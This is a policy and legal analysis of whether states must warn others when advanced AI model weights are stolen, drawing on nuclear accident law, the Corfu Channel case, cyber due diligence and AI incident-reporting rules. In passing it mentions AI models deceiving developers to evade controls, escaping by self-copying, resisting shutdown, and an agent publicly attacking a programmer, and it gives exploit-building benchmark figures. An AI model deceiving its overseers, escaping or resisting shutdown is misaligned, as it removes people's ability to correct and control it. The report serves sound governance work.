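| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |

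The testers disagree on whether open-weight models lag further behind in cyber skills than in general. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 suggest a smaller lag in cyber skills, while Epoch AI's two estimates suggest a larger one. A government that knew only the overall lag could not tell whether the lag was larger or smaller in the skill it was worried about.

### One stolen model over a year

Suppose a thief had copied the weights of Claude Mythos Preview on 10 April 2026. No such theft is known, but later test results give some idea of how useful the copy would have been.

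A leak of Mythos's weights in April would have mattered a great deal to another state. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by the Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), describes Mythos as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic let only selected defenders use it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model that spring, did about as well on AISI's short tasks as a closed model from the previous November.

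Four months later, on 10 August, the thief would still have had an ability to build exploits that nobody could get from a downloadable model, even though Epoch AI's average would suggest that open-weight models had just caught up. Kimi K3, probably the strongest open-weight model, scored 32 percent on ExploitBench. Leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder. These scores understate the gap because the test gives credit for partial progress, while an attacker needs to complete the last step, running his own code on the victim's machine. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 managed this for none of the 41 flaws, and the strongest comparison models for 20 on average.

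The gap then closed quickly. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Japan's AI Safety Institute concluded that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). When a developer trains for one skill, the lag in that skill can shrink within weeks while the average lag hardly changes.

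Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying open-weight models as dangerous. Other evidence suggests that the stolen copy would have kept some of its lead. Counting back Barry's 6 to 7 months from August gives early 2026, before Mythos. GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multistage attacks in Irregular's tests, whereas leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate evaluations. Someone could have used GLM-5.3 to write a browser exploit by September, but might still have preferred the stolen model for working its way through a company's network.

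By April 2027, a year after the theft, open-weight models will probably have overtaken Mythos in most cyber skills if the lag stays below eight months. But whoever holds the stolen copy may have improved it with further training. The cyber results also give no reason to expect open-weight models to overtake Mythos in biology. Leading models already outperform experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If developers of open-weight models left dangerous biology out of their training data, a stolen model could keep its advantage there for years.

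### Who can run the copy

How dangerous leaked weights are depends partly on whether the holder has the computing power to run them. GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At two bytes each, they take up 640 gigabytes and need five chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each. Two chips are enough if the holder compresses the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality. The blogger jyn argues that almost anyone with some savings can run this model day and night.

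Getting something harmful out of it also takes little work. Kumari reports that Anthropic's testers used the Flash version to combine two publicly known flaws into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, and cost $20.40.

A rich holder can still get more out of the same model than a poor holder can. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete hacking tasks that take human experts 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens to work with, and 10.5 hours when it had ten million, according to The Decoder. Each of AISI's attempts at a cyber range with Claude Opus 4.6 used up to 100 million tokens and cost about $85. Ten thousand such attempts would cost $850,000, which a government could easily afford but most amateurs could not.

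Anyone rating a leaked model therefore has to assume something about who holds it. The state of origin will often not know, so it is safer to assume a competent team with plenty of computing power. This assumption matters less for a model that runs on two chips, because almost any criminal group could afford to use it.

### What a warned state could do

After a reactor accident, a warned government can hand out iodine tablets, which fill the thyroid gland with harmless iodine so that it absorbs less of the radioactive kind. They work best if people take them shortly before exposure or within a few hours after, and they don't protect against caesium. Controls on food can start later and last for months. Inspectors test milk, ban any that exceeds the limit and lift the ban when the readings fall.

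Like iodine tablets, security updates protect against particular dangers and have to be in place beforehand. If a government were warned that a model with strong hacking skills had leaked, it could order hospitals, power companies and its own offices to install updates within a day instead of waiting for the next scheduled maintenance. Speed matters because attackers can study an update to find the flaw it repairs. When Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox fixes to Mythos Preview, the model built working exploits from eight of them on its own.

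But users can install an update only once it is available. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had built exploits from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A warning to the country where the victims live would not have gotten the fixes to users sooner, though a warning to the software's developers might have.

Updates also don't fix flaws that nobody has found. To find them first, defenders need a model about as good as the thief's. Fasano and colleagues report that early access to Mythos Preview helped trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *The zero-days are numbered*, by Firefox's developer Mozilla, argues that defenders now have a chance to win decisively, though a team may have to put all its other work aside. However, a rural hospital with old equipment doesn't have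 full-time security engineers as Mozilla does. A notice would be more useful if the developer also offered defenders in the warned states access to the model.

If the leaked model is good at biology, the useful precautions involve companies that make DNA to order. These companies can compare each order with the genes of dangerous viruses and bacteria. A warned government could require them to check shorter pieces, in case a buyer splits up an order, and to confirm who their customers are. But a buyer can order from abroad, so these checks work only if the other countries where such companies operate have been warned too.

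Governments can also watch for misuse. Banks and network operators could look for unusual waves of attacks, and companies that rent out chips could check new customers who want enough to run the leaked model. Detecting misuse is much harder than testing milk for caesium, because an investigator who finds an exploit usually can't tell which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all. Governments also have no measurement to show when they can end these precautions, which have to stay in place anyway once open-weight models catch up with the leaked one.

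### If a warning permits no protective step

Someone could object that the 1986 Convention is meant to help governments limit harm to their people, and that a notice they cannot act on does not help them do that. The objection has some force for leaked weights because governments should already be installing software updates and screening DNA orders. If open-weight models will match the stolen one in a few months, a state that waits for a notice before protecting its hospitals is badly prepared anyway.

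But those months are valuable. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can get ready before similar skills become available without safeguards. A theft takes away whatever preparation time is left. Had Z.ai's two-week delay ended on schedule, anyone could have downloaded GLM-5.3 from 28 August. A theft of Mythos on 10 April would then have taken from defenders 20 weeks of preparation against automated exploit-building, while a theft on 10 August would have taken only 18 days. By October, a theft would have made almost no difference to their preparation time, at least for this skill.

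In 20 weeks a government could take its most outdated systems off the internet and pay for emergency maintenance it would otherwise have put off until the next budget. Lost preparation time is therefore a fairly practical measure of a leak's significance, although the state of origin would have to forecast it. In April nobody knew when GLM-5.3 would appear. Based on past lags of 4 to 10 months, officials could have expected an equivalent open-weight model between August and the following February. Even an August release would have justified a notice.

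The state of origin should not decide whether a warning would be useful. It does not know which systems other countries run or how quickly they can change them, and a government that wanted to hide a leak could always say that nothing could be done. The IAEA's safety standard avoids this problem for radiation by tying a significant release to the doses at which people need protection, so a release is still significant if the neighbouring country has run out of iodine tablets. A similar rule for weights could count a leak as significant if it would give a reasonably well-prepared government a reason to act that open-weight models do not already give it.

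The objection is right about vague notices. A government told only that an advanced model has leaked somewhere cannot tell whether to call its hospitals' IT departments or its DNA companies. A useful notice would have to describe what the model can do without its safeguards, how far it is ahead of open-weight models in each dangerous skill, and how much computing power it needs. The developer would have to supply much of this, preferably from tests it ran before the theft.

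## Does international law recognise harm that crosses a border without a physical path?

Under Article 2 of the 1986 Convention, the state of origin must warn states that are or may be "physically affected". If an attacker uses a leaked AI model to lock a foreign hospital out of its patient records, the hospital is badly harmed, but no physical substance like fallout has reached it. States also have duties under general international law, which binds them even without a treaty on the specific subject. If those duties covered digital harm, a government might already have to warn others of a leak, and negotiators could copy an existing trigger based on effects.

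International law only partly supports a duty to warn other states of a digital leak. The rules on pollution and similar harm include a duty to notify, but they cover only harm that crosses the border by a physical path. The rules on cyber operations also cover harm without a physical path, but they usually apply only once somebody is attacking another state, and governments disagree on whether they are binding.

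### The limit to physical consequences

The International Law Commission is a United Nations body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law. Its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) contains 19 articles on lawful activities that might harm other countries. The articles apply only to activities that risk causing such harm "through their physical consequences".

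The articles are not a treaty. Their main drafter, Pemmaraju (2023), recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly took note of them, and the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* lists no treaty based on them. But they partly reflect customary law. In *Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations in International Law*, Kenny (2023) rejects a binding duty of care for cyber operations but accepts that in environmental law states must notify one another of emergencies that may cross a border.

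The Commission added the physical limit to keep the topic manageable by leaving out harm caused by a state's monetary or social policies. Otherwise a country might have used the articles to complain that a neighbour's higher interest rates had put its people out of work. This reason has nothing to do with computers, and a rule restricted to leaked weights would not allow such complaints. One could therefore argue that the limit should not apply to weights.

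The wording is harder to reconcile with a leak of weights. The Commission explained that the activity itself must have a physical quality and that the consequences must result from that quality. A data centre has physical qualities, such as the heat it gives off, but they do not cause a cyberattack carried out using weights stolen from it. Even if the attack causes a power cut, the physical damage results from what the attacker did with the model.

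Some governments no longer insist on the physical limit. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a page by NATO's cyber defence centre, collects national positions on the subject. In 2023 Costa Rica repeated the Commission's wording on preventing transboundary harm almost exactly, but applied it to non-physical harm as well, including harm caused through computers. Its examples include disinformation campaigns and online incitement to hostility. A rule that broad could cover much ordinary political argument, so negotiators who drop the physical limit will probably need to set a different one.

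### Risk, significance and the duty to notify

The Commission's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its magnitude, would suit leaked weights better than Article 1 of the 1986 Convention does. The Commission's articles cover a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, but not a very low probability of merely significant harm.

The Commission gave no percentages, but a 1 percent chance that somebody will use leaked weights to start an epidemic would probably count as a low probability of disaster. The same chance that somebody will use them to rob one foreign company probably would not. The 1986 wording gives a government much less room to disregard unlikely harm.

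This definition does not depend on distance, so a state can be "likely to be affected" without bordering the state of origin, and several states can be affected at once. A government cannot avoid its obligations by underestimating the danger, because the test is what a properly informed observer would have known.

The Commission also explained "significant" more fully than the 1986 Convention does. The harm must be more than "detectable" but need not be "serious" or "substantial". It must have a real effect on something like health, industry or property, and that effect must be measurable by objective standards. Officials could count the operations cancelled after an attack on a hospital, but on the day of the leak they could only forecast such harm.

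The Commission noted that what counts as significant may also change over time, as people learn more or come to value something they had neglected. For AI models, it could change within months as open-weight models catch up.

Some participants in the drafting wanted a list of hazardous activities, like the one in the 1986 Convention. The Commission declined, partly because new technology would soon make the list outdated. It also thought the danger usually depends on how and where people carry out an activity. A list of particular AI models would face the same objection.

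Under Article 17, as the International Law Commission (2001) drafted it that June, the state of origin must notify "without delay" the states that an emergency is likely to affect and give them all relevant information it has. The commentary explains that this means immediately after the state learns of the emergency. The Commission cited the 1986 Convention as containing a similar obligation. It added that an emergency can result from human conduct and that the measures taken do not rule out claims for compensation.

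Most of this would suit a warning about stolen weights. But Article 17 covers only emergencies that concern activities within the scope of the articles, so the physical limit applies to warnings too. Article 17 would therefore probably not require a government to warn anyone about a leak.

### A minefield in Albanian waters

The best precedent for a duty to warn that needs no special treaty is the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. Kenny notes that the explosions killed 44 sailors.

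Britain claimed that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's help, but the Court found the evidence insufficient and never established who had laid them. It held Albania responsible anyway, because Albania must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody.

The Court inferred this knowledge from indirect evidence, since Albania's control of its waters was not enough by itself to establish it. The Court accepted such evidence because a state that suffers harm usually cannot investigate inside another country. Albania had been watching the strait closely and had fired at passing ships. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the field would have taken at least two hours. The Court's experts sent a boat without lights past a lookout post on a moonless night, and observers saw it from 570 metres away. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines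 without Albania's knowledge.

Albania should have told shipping in general about the minefield and warned the approaching British ships. The Court derived these duties from elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights of other states.

The Court also considered whether Albania had time to give a warning. If the mines were laid the night before, Albania might not have had time to notify all shipping. But lookouts reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, which was long enough to warn them.

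The judgment offers less guidance on the law than this suggests, because the two governments did not dispute the law. Albania's lawyer accepted that his country would have been responsible if it had known about the mines in time. The Court therefore mainly had to decide what Albania knew, and had little reason to define the limits of a duty to warn.

### How far the duty carries over to a leak

A government that knew of a weight leak could not excuse its silence because it had not identified the thief. Albania had to warn ships about mines even though it was not known who had laid them. The Court said that Albania should have notified shipping in general, so a duty to warn can arise before anybody knows who the victims will be. If the same reasoning applied to weights, a government could not stay silent merely because it had no particular country to notify.

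The Court's treatment of time is also useful. If investigators learn that a thief is about to use a stolen model against a particular foreign bank, they may need days to prepare a reliable notice for every government, but they can call the bank's government at once.

The main difference is that the mines stayed in place, so Albania could see them, remove them and warn approaching ships. A copy of stolen weights may already be abroad. The comparison works much better if the thief runs the stolen model on servers in the state of origin, because the danger is then still on that state's territory.

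Kenny objects more broadly that Albania's duty of care arose from British ships' right to pass through the strait, and that the Court created no general duty of prevention that could be extended from the sea to computers. He adds that the Court later warned, in the Bosnian genocide case, against generalising from one duty of prevention to another. This is a strong argument against treating the judgment as a complete statement of the law on warnings. But the Court listed considerations of humanity separately from freedom of navigation, and concern for human life applies to hospital patients as well as sailors.

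Knowledge would be harder to prove for leaked weights. No test like the one with the unlit boat could show what a government knew about a theft from a company's network, and the government might in fact not know if the developer had not reported it. Under the judgment, a state asked about a wrongful act on its territory cannot simply plead ignorance and may have to explain what it did to find out, but it is not presumed to know everything that happens there. A government that does not require companies to report leaks may therefore find its silence easier to defend than one that does.

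### Cyber operations

Many governments rely on the same judgment for cyber operations. Under the duty they call due diligence, a state must take care to keep others from using its territory to harm other states. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, records its experts' unanimous agreement that such a duty exists, according to CCDCOE.

According to CCDCOE, a state breaches this duty only if someone carries out an operation from or through its territory that would have been unlawful if the state had done it, and the operation has serious adverse consequences for the victim state. The state whose territory was used must also have known about the operation, or been in a position where it should have known, and have failed to take feasible measures against it.

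Governments disagree on whether the duty is binding. CCDCOE counts Australia, France, Germany, Japan and eight others among the states that accept it as law, while Canada, Israel and New Zealand describe it as a voluntary norm. The UK government argues that state practice is not yet sufficient to establish a customary rule, because states have called the duty a non-binding norm. A 2026 study of NATO members, summarised in ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, found that most regard the duty as binding but that the United States and Britain do not. The American position matters most for weights because American companies own many of the leading closed models.

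The national positions also differ on what harm is required and on whether a state must tell the victim:

| Position | Is the duty binding? | Harm to another state | Informing that state |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union (2024) | Yes | A violation of international law | Encourages information sharing |
| Austria (2024) | Yes | A violation of its rights | Required at a minimum |
| Canada (2022) | No | Significant effects, under way or imminent | Not mentioned |
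| Costa Rica (2023) | Yes | A violation of its rights | An example of diligent conduct |
| Czech Republic (2024) | Yes, in its own view | Serious consequences, not necessarily physical | Possibly required |

Austria comes closest to a clear duty to warn, but it requires a state to inform the "injured state" of a cyber activity that violates that state's rights. Obtaining a copy of a model does not by itself violate the rights of most countries. The Czech Republic says expressly that the duty arises only when the target state suffers serious consequences. Both effect triggers are therefore stricter than the one in the 1986 Convention, which can require notice before any radioactive material has escaped.

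For the theft itself, the developer's government may be the one owed a warning. If hackers in one country break into a developer's network in another, the country the hackers are in has to act, and under Austria's view may have to inform the developer's government. The developer's government is the injured party and doesn't yet owe anyone a warning. Its own duty would become relevant only if someone later used its territory to attack others with the model.

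### Is the duty already law?

The two sides in this dispute interpret the same history differently. *‘Cyber Due Diligence’* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) describes a "patchwork" of existing protective duties that states also have in the cyber context. One attraction of this view is that a state can be accountable for harmful operations from its territory even if nobody can prove who carried them out.

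Kenny answers that the International Court of Justice has always started from a specific rule, such as the right of passage or a treaty on a shared river, before asking how much care that rule requires. He also cites consensus reports by UN groups of experts from 25 governments, which describe due diligence in cyberspace as voluntary and non-binding. He argues that scholars who claim otherwise are proposing new law.

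Several positions published after Kenny's article weaken the second argument. Austria, the Czech Republic and the African Union, which has 55 member states, all said in 2024 that the duty binds states. But these are statements of principle, and custom also depends on what governments do. Even if Kenny is wrong about cyber operations, his caution seems right for weight leaks. An argument that governments already have to report such leaks would need to combine the Commission's early trigger with the non-physical harm that some states accept for cyber operations, and few governments have endorsed that combination.

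*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes another route, through human rights law. It argues that states must protect people's lives, at home and abroad, against dangers from AI developed on their territory. It relies on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has said that states can be responsible for significant damage to people outside their territory if it results from activities within it. On this argument, the duty applies whether the danger travels through air or cables.

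If this is correct, the measures a state must take after a serious leak could include warning other governments. But the court was discussing environmental damage, which has a physical path, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* extends its reasoning to AI by analogy. The argument also covers only threats to life, so it would support a duty to warn more strongly for a model that can design a pathogen than for one that empties bank accounts.

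*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) examines responsibility and compensation after AI has harmed people in another country. It finds the rules underdeveloped and sees rivalry between governments as an obstacle to better ones. The resulting uncertainty about liability can also keep a government from warning other states.

### The thief's decision

The state of origin might argue that a thief's decisions, rather than the leak, cause the harm. A radioactive plume contaminates a field without further human action, whereas someone who steals weights must run them and choose a target before any harm occurs.

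The Commission's articles offer some support for this. According to the commentary, they cover the danger that a weapons stockpile will explode by accident, because that danger comes from the properties of the explosives. They do not cover the danger that somebody will use the weapons in a war, because storing weapons does not in itself lead to their use. Stored weights cannot explode, so they endanger other countries only if somebody uses them.

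The International Law Commission's June draft had also said that the consequences must not flow "from an intervening policy decision". The final commentary leaves these words out. The deletion would be a weak basis for a duty, even if it suggests that a later human decision no longer matters, because the stockpile example remained. The deleted words would hardly have applied to a criminal's plan to rob a bank anyway, since that is not a policy decision.

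The thief's decision matters more for compensation than for warnings. It may be unfair to make the state of origin pay for all the harm a thief does with a stolen model. But the people at risk need to protect themselves whoever is to blame, and a warning costs far less than compensation. Cyber due diligence exists because people deliberately use one country's territory to harm another. Australia took a similar view in 1986, when it interpreted "accident" to include sabotage.

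Albania's duty also followed from a deliberate act by others, but the comparison is imperfect because, once somebody had laid the mines, any large enough ship could set one off without anyone making another decision. A leaked model would be most like a minefield if it copied itself out and attacked foreign computers without instructions, since the leak would then cause harm without any further human decision. Even so, the harm would not come from a physical quality of the weights, so the Commission's articles would probably still not apply.

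### Which state would have to give the warning?

Suppose an American developer keeps a copy of its weights in a data centre in Norway, and a thief in a third country copies them over the internet. Any of the three countries could arguably be the state of origin, but each will know different things about the leak.

| State | Why it might have to warn others | What it is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
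| Home state of the developer | The company is under its jurisdiction | What the model can do, if the developer tells it |
| State where the server is | The leak happened on its territory | That there was a break-in, if the data centre reports it |
| State where the thief is | The thief acted from its territory | Perhaps nothing, unless it helped |

When two states have competing claims to jurisdiction over an activity, the International Law Commission gives priority to the state where it takes place, and that state must comply with the articles. For the storage of the weights, that state is Norway. But Norwegian officials may not have known the model was there, and they could not easily find out how dangerous it is.

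The Commission made an exception for foreign ships passing through a state's coastal waters: the country whose flag the ship flies (the flag state) is responsible for it, not the coastal state. Similarly, it would make little sense to hold a country responsible for weights that merely pass through its cables. Weights that stay in a foreign data centre for months are less like a passing ship. Still, negotiators could treat the developer's home state like a flag state, because it can question the company and is best placed to describe the model.

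Article 1 of the 1986 Convention also supports this view, since it covers facilities of companies under a state's jurisdiction or control. But it does not settle which state has priority when a company from one country operates in another. The word "control" does not settle this either, because the Commission uses it for a state that exercises power over a place without a legal right to it, as in a military occupation, not for a company's control of its own files.

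When more than one state has jurisdiction, the Commission expects each to comply and, where appropriate, to do so jointly. This is a sensible starting point for warnings, because a duplicate notice does much less harm than a missing one could. But if Norway assumes that the United States will send the notice, while the United States waits for Norway to confirm the break-in, other governments may hear nothing for days. A treaty could avoid this by making the developer's home state responsible for the notice and requiring the state with the server to immediately pass on what it knows.

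## What triggers do AI rules and proposals already use for leaked weights?

A government can warn other states of a leak only if it knows about it, and it will usually depend on the developer to find out. California, New York and the European Union have each adopted rules on when developers must report incidents involving their most advanced models. Under both American laws, a developer has to report a theft of weights only after someone has been harmed. The EU's code of practice has a trigger much closer to the theft, but companies choose whether to sign it.

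### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. Training a model with 200 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about a quarter of that, so the act would not require a report if that model's weights leaked.

Developers above the threshold must report "critical safety incidents". According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration (copying them out), counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) also includes property damage in one passage but omits it in another. The Assembly's wording supports the version without property damage.

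Property loss counts only under a separate heading, for harm from a catastrophic risk. That heading requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have carried out one of a few listed acts, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or conducting a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If a thief used a stolen model to take $200 million from foreign banks and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft, even if the banks traced the attack to its model.

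The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out information that the public could find elsewhere. This exception resembles a test of marginal capability, but the bill text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) requires the other source to be "other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model adaptable to many tasks. A developer therefore can't rely on the exception merely because a free open-weight model gives the same dangerous answer.

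California requires developers to report one kind of incident even if it causes no harm. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The legislature thus accepted risk as a trigger for this kind of incident, but not for stolen weights.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Read literally, the 24-hour deadline does not cover a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, even if the developer expects an attack the next day.

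The definition does not specify where the victim has to be, so a death in a Brazilian hospital could make a theft reportable in California. But Brazil would not get a warning, because the office publishes only anonymised and aggregated data once a year, and a foreign government could not tell from that data whose weights had leaked.

### New York's abandoned trigger

New York's legislature originally passed a much broader trigger in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It defined a safety incident as an event that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. The National Law Review lists the theft, misappropriation, inadvertent release and escape of model weights among these events. These terms covered outside thieves, dishonest employees, accidental publication and a model that copies itself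 out.

This was not quite an event trigger, because the developer also needed evidence that the leak increased risk. A leak of an obsolete model might not have qualified. But nobody had to be hurt first, and the developer had 72 hours to report once it had enough information to reasonably believe an incident had occurred.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She had reportedly threatened to veto it or replace the whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). The compromise replaced much of the original text with California's wording. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

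New York's amended RAISE Act requires developers to report unauthorised access to weights only if it causes harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. The harms are probably the same as in California's law, since the amendments aligned key definitions. The two laws define catastrophic risk identically, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

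The 72-hour reporting period remained, but it starts later. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul counted the hours from the developer's "determination" that a critical safety incident has occurred. A developer that spends a month deciding whether an attacker used its stolen weights therefore has a month and three days to report. The Austrian, Italian and Swiss draft of 1986 had a similar weakness.

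New York's switch to a harm trigger is weak evidence against broader triggers. The original version never took effect, so it could not have produced too many needless reports. The governor wanted New York's law to match California's, which is a reason for uniform rules but not for a harm trigger in particular.

Reports will go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. According to Davis Polk, that office can approve federal laws or guidance as alternative reporting standards. If the federal government adopted a trigger that did not depend on harm, the office could approve it and spare companies a separate report.

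### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must report serious incidents without undue delay. The reports go to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
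- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This is still a harm trigger, but it is broader than California's. Serious harm to property is enough, without any billion-dollar threshold.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. It names the exfiltration of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and gives signatories five days to report it. Gomez and colleagues explain that a reasonably likely causal connection between the signatory's model and the breach is enough, even without proof.

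A company that wanted to stay silent could still draw two arguments from the wording, though neither is very convincing. The first is that the code only implements the Act, under which an incident is not serious until it has led to harm. The second is that the company's model did not cause the breach, since human hackers stole it. But the code mentions exfiltration by name, which would add little if companies could wait until people were injured, because the injuries would make the incident reportable anyway. Gomez and colleagues do, however, count the Act itself among the laws that generally require confirmed harm.

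The EU's general cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive of 2022, already has a trigger based on the effects of digital incidents, which is closer to the wording of the 1986 Convention. Companies in sectors such as energy, banking, health and digital infrastructure must report an incident that could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or harm others, even if the damage is non-material. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The directive also provides for notice across borders if the incident affects two or more member states. It is unclear whether AI developers belong to one of the covered sectors, and a theft of weights from one company may not count as affecting a second country until somebody uses the copy there.

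### One theft under three sets of rules

Suppose a thief copies the weights of a model with strong hacking skills, and the developer discovers the theft on 1 May 2027. Both American laws apply to the developer, which has also signed the EU code. In August an attacker uses the copy to lock a foreign hospital out of its patient records, and a patient dies. On 20 September investigators prove to the developer that the attacker used its model, and the developer accepts this the same day. No further deaths are imminent.

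| Rule | What makes the theft reportable | Latest date for the report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The patient's death | 5 October | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | The patient's death | 23 September | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| EU code | The theft, unless the company can insist on harm | 6 May | The EU's AI Office |

The American reports would have arrived more than a month after the attack. If the investigators had never identified the model, neither law would have required a report. A report in May would have left about three months to warn the hospital's government, but it is unclear whether any of the three recipients would have had to do so.

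### A proposal that does not wait for harm

Gomez and colleagues, most of them researchers in the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, want officials to escalate some leaks internationally before anyone confirms harm. They point out that a developer can see that its weights have leaked but not what happens to them afterwards. A rule that requires confirmed harm therefore depends on something the developer can't observe. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, the shorter of their two papers, adds that developers see most hazards first and have the least incentive to report them, which is an argument for making reports compulsory.

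Their framework consists of eight criteria, which they selected from 27 candidates after comparing AI laws with rules for health, finance, nuclear safety and other fields. An official works through them in order until one of them leads to a decision:

1. Was AI a causal factor? If it clearly was not, the official discards the case.
2. Is the system in scope? The framework itself excludes no fields, not even military ones.
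3. Does the incident meet a condition for immediate escalation?
4. Is it part of a broader pattern? If so, the official adds up the harm from the related incidents.
5. Has there been harm of a recognised kind, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale of severity? If so, the official escalates.
6. Does containing the incident, or responding to its spread across borders, require international coordination?
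7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others?
8. Was there a near miss that reveals a danger elsewhere? If so, the official sends an alert, which is less than a full escalation.

Criterion 3 contains the trigger for leaks. The official escalates at once if someone has exfiltrated the weights of a model "whose unmitigated capabilities pose a significant uplift in misuse risk" and nobody has confirmed containment. The official also escalates at once if AI provides expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or if a developer cannot confirm that it can still correct or shut down its system. The criterion is based partly on the short list of diseases that states must always report under the International Health Regulations.

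For weights, this is an event trigger with two qualifications. The first, that containment is unconfirmed, works like the presumption of notification that Australia and Italy wanted in 1986, because doubt about where the copies are leads to notification. The second, that the uplift is "significant", is harder to apply. Gomez and colleagues criticise legal thresholds that officials cannot test under time pressure, but they do not define how much uplift is significant.

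They give three conditions that together justify escalation without confirmed harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely unless someone acts, and no single actor can see both the source of the danger and the harm. The last condition fits leaked weights very well, since the developer knows about the theft while a hospital abroad may know only that it has been attacked. The first may also apply, because there may be little time to stop the first copy from spreading, though defenders can have months to prepare if the leaked model is ahead of open-weight models.

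The probability of severe harm is the weakest part of the case. A criminal group with a model that writes exploits will probably use it, but a government might keep its copy for research. The framework includes no estimate of either probability. A moderate probability may be enough to justify a warning because the harm could be disastrous, but that argument doesn't show that harm is likely.

Without criterion 3, the framework would probably miss a theft if the stolen copy had not been used, because criterion 6 concerns harm that has already occurred in at least two countries or is still spreading. Gomez and colleagues describe the 1986 trigger as depending on whether a release crosses borders, not on its severity. That description is incomplete, because Article 1 also requires that the release could be significant for another state. But the Convention covers releases that are only likely,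 so it can require notice when criterion 6 would not.

### Ten incidents, none of them a theft of weights

Gomez and colleagues tested the framework on ten real or alleged incidents and on variants in which they changed some facts. Five of the ten incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
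| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| Chatbot users in many countries suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign | Escalate |
| A network of websites planted disinformation for AI models to train on | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert |
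| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Police in India disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard |
| OpenAI did not alert police to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The framework worked best for separate, serious events in which AI's role was easy to trace. But nobody in these cases stole or published model weights, so the test did not measure how well the trigger for leaks works. The nearest case is Moltbook, where security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords. The platform could close that hole within hours and replace the tokens, but leaked weights keep working even if the developer replaces them.

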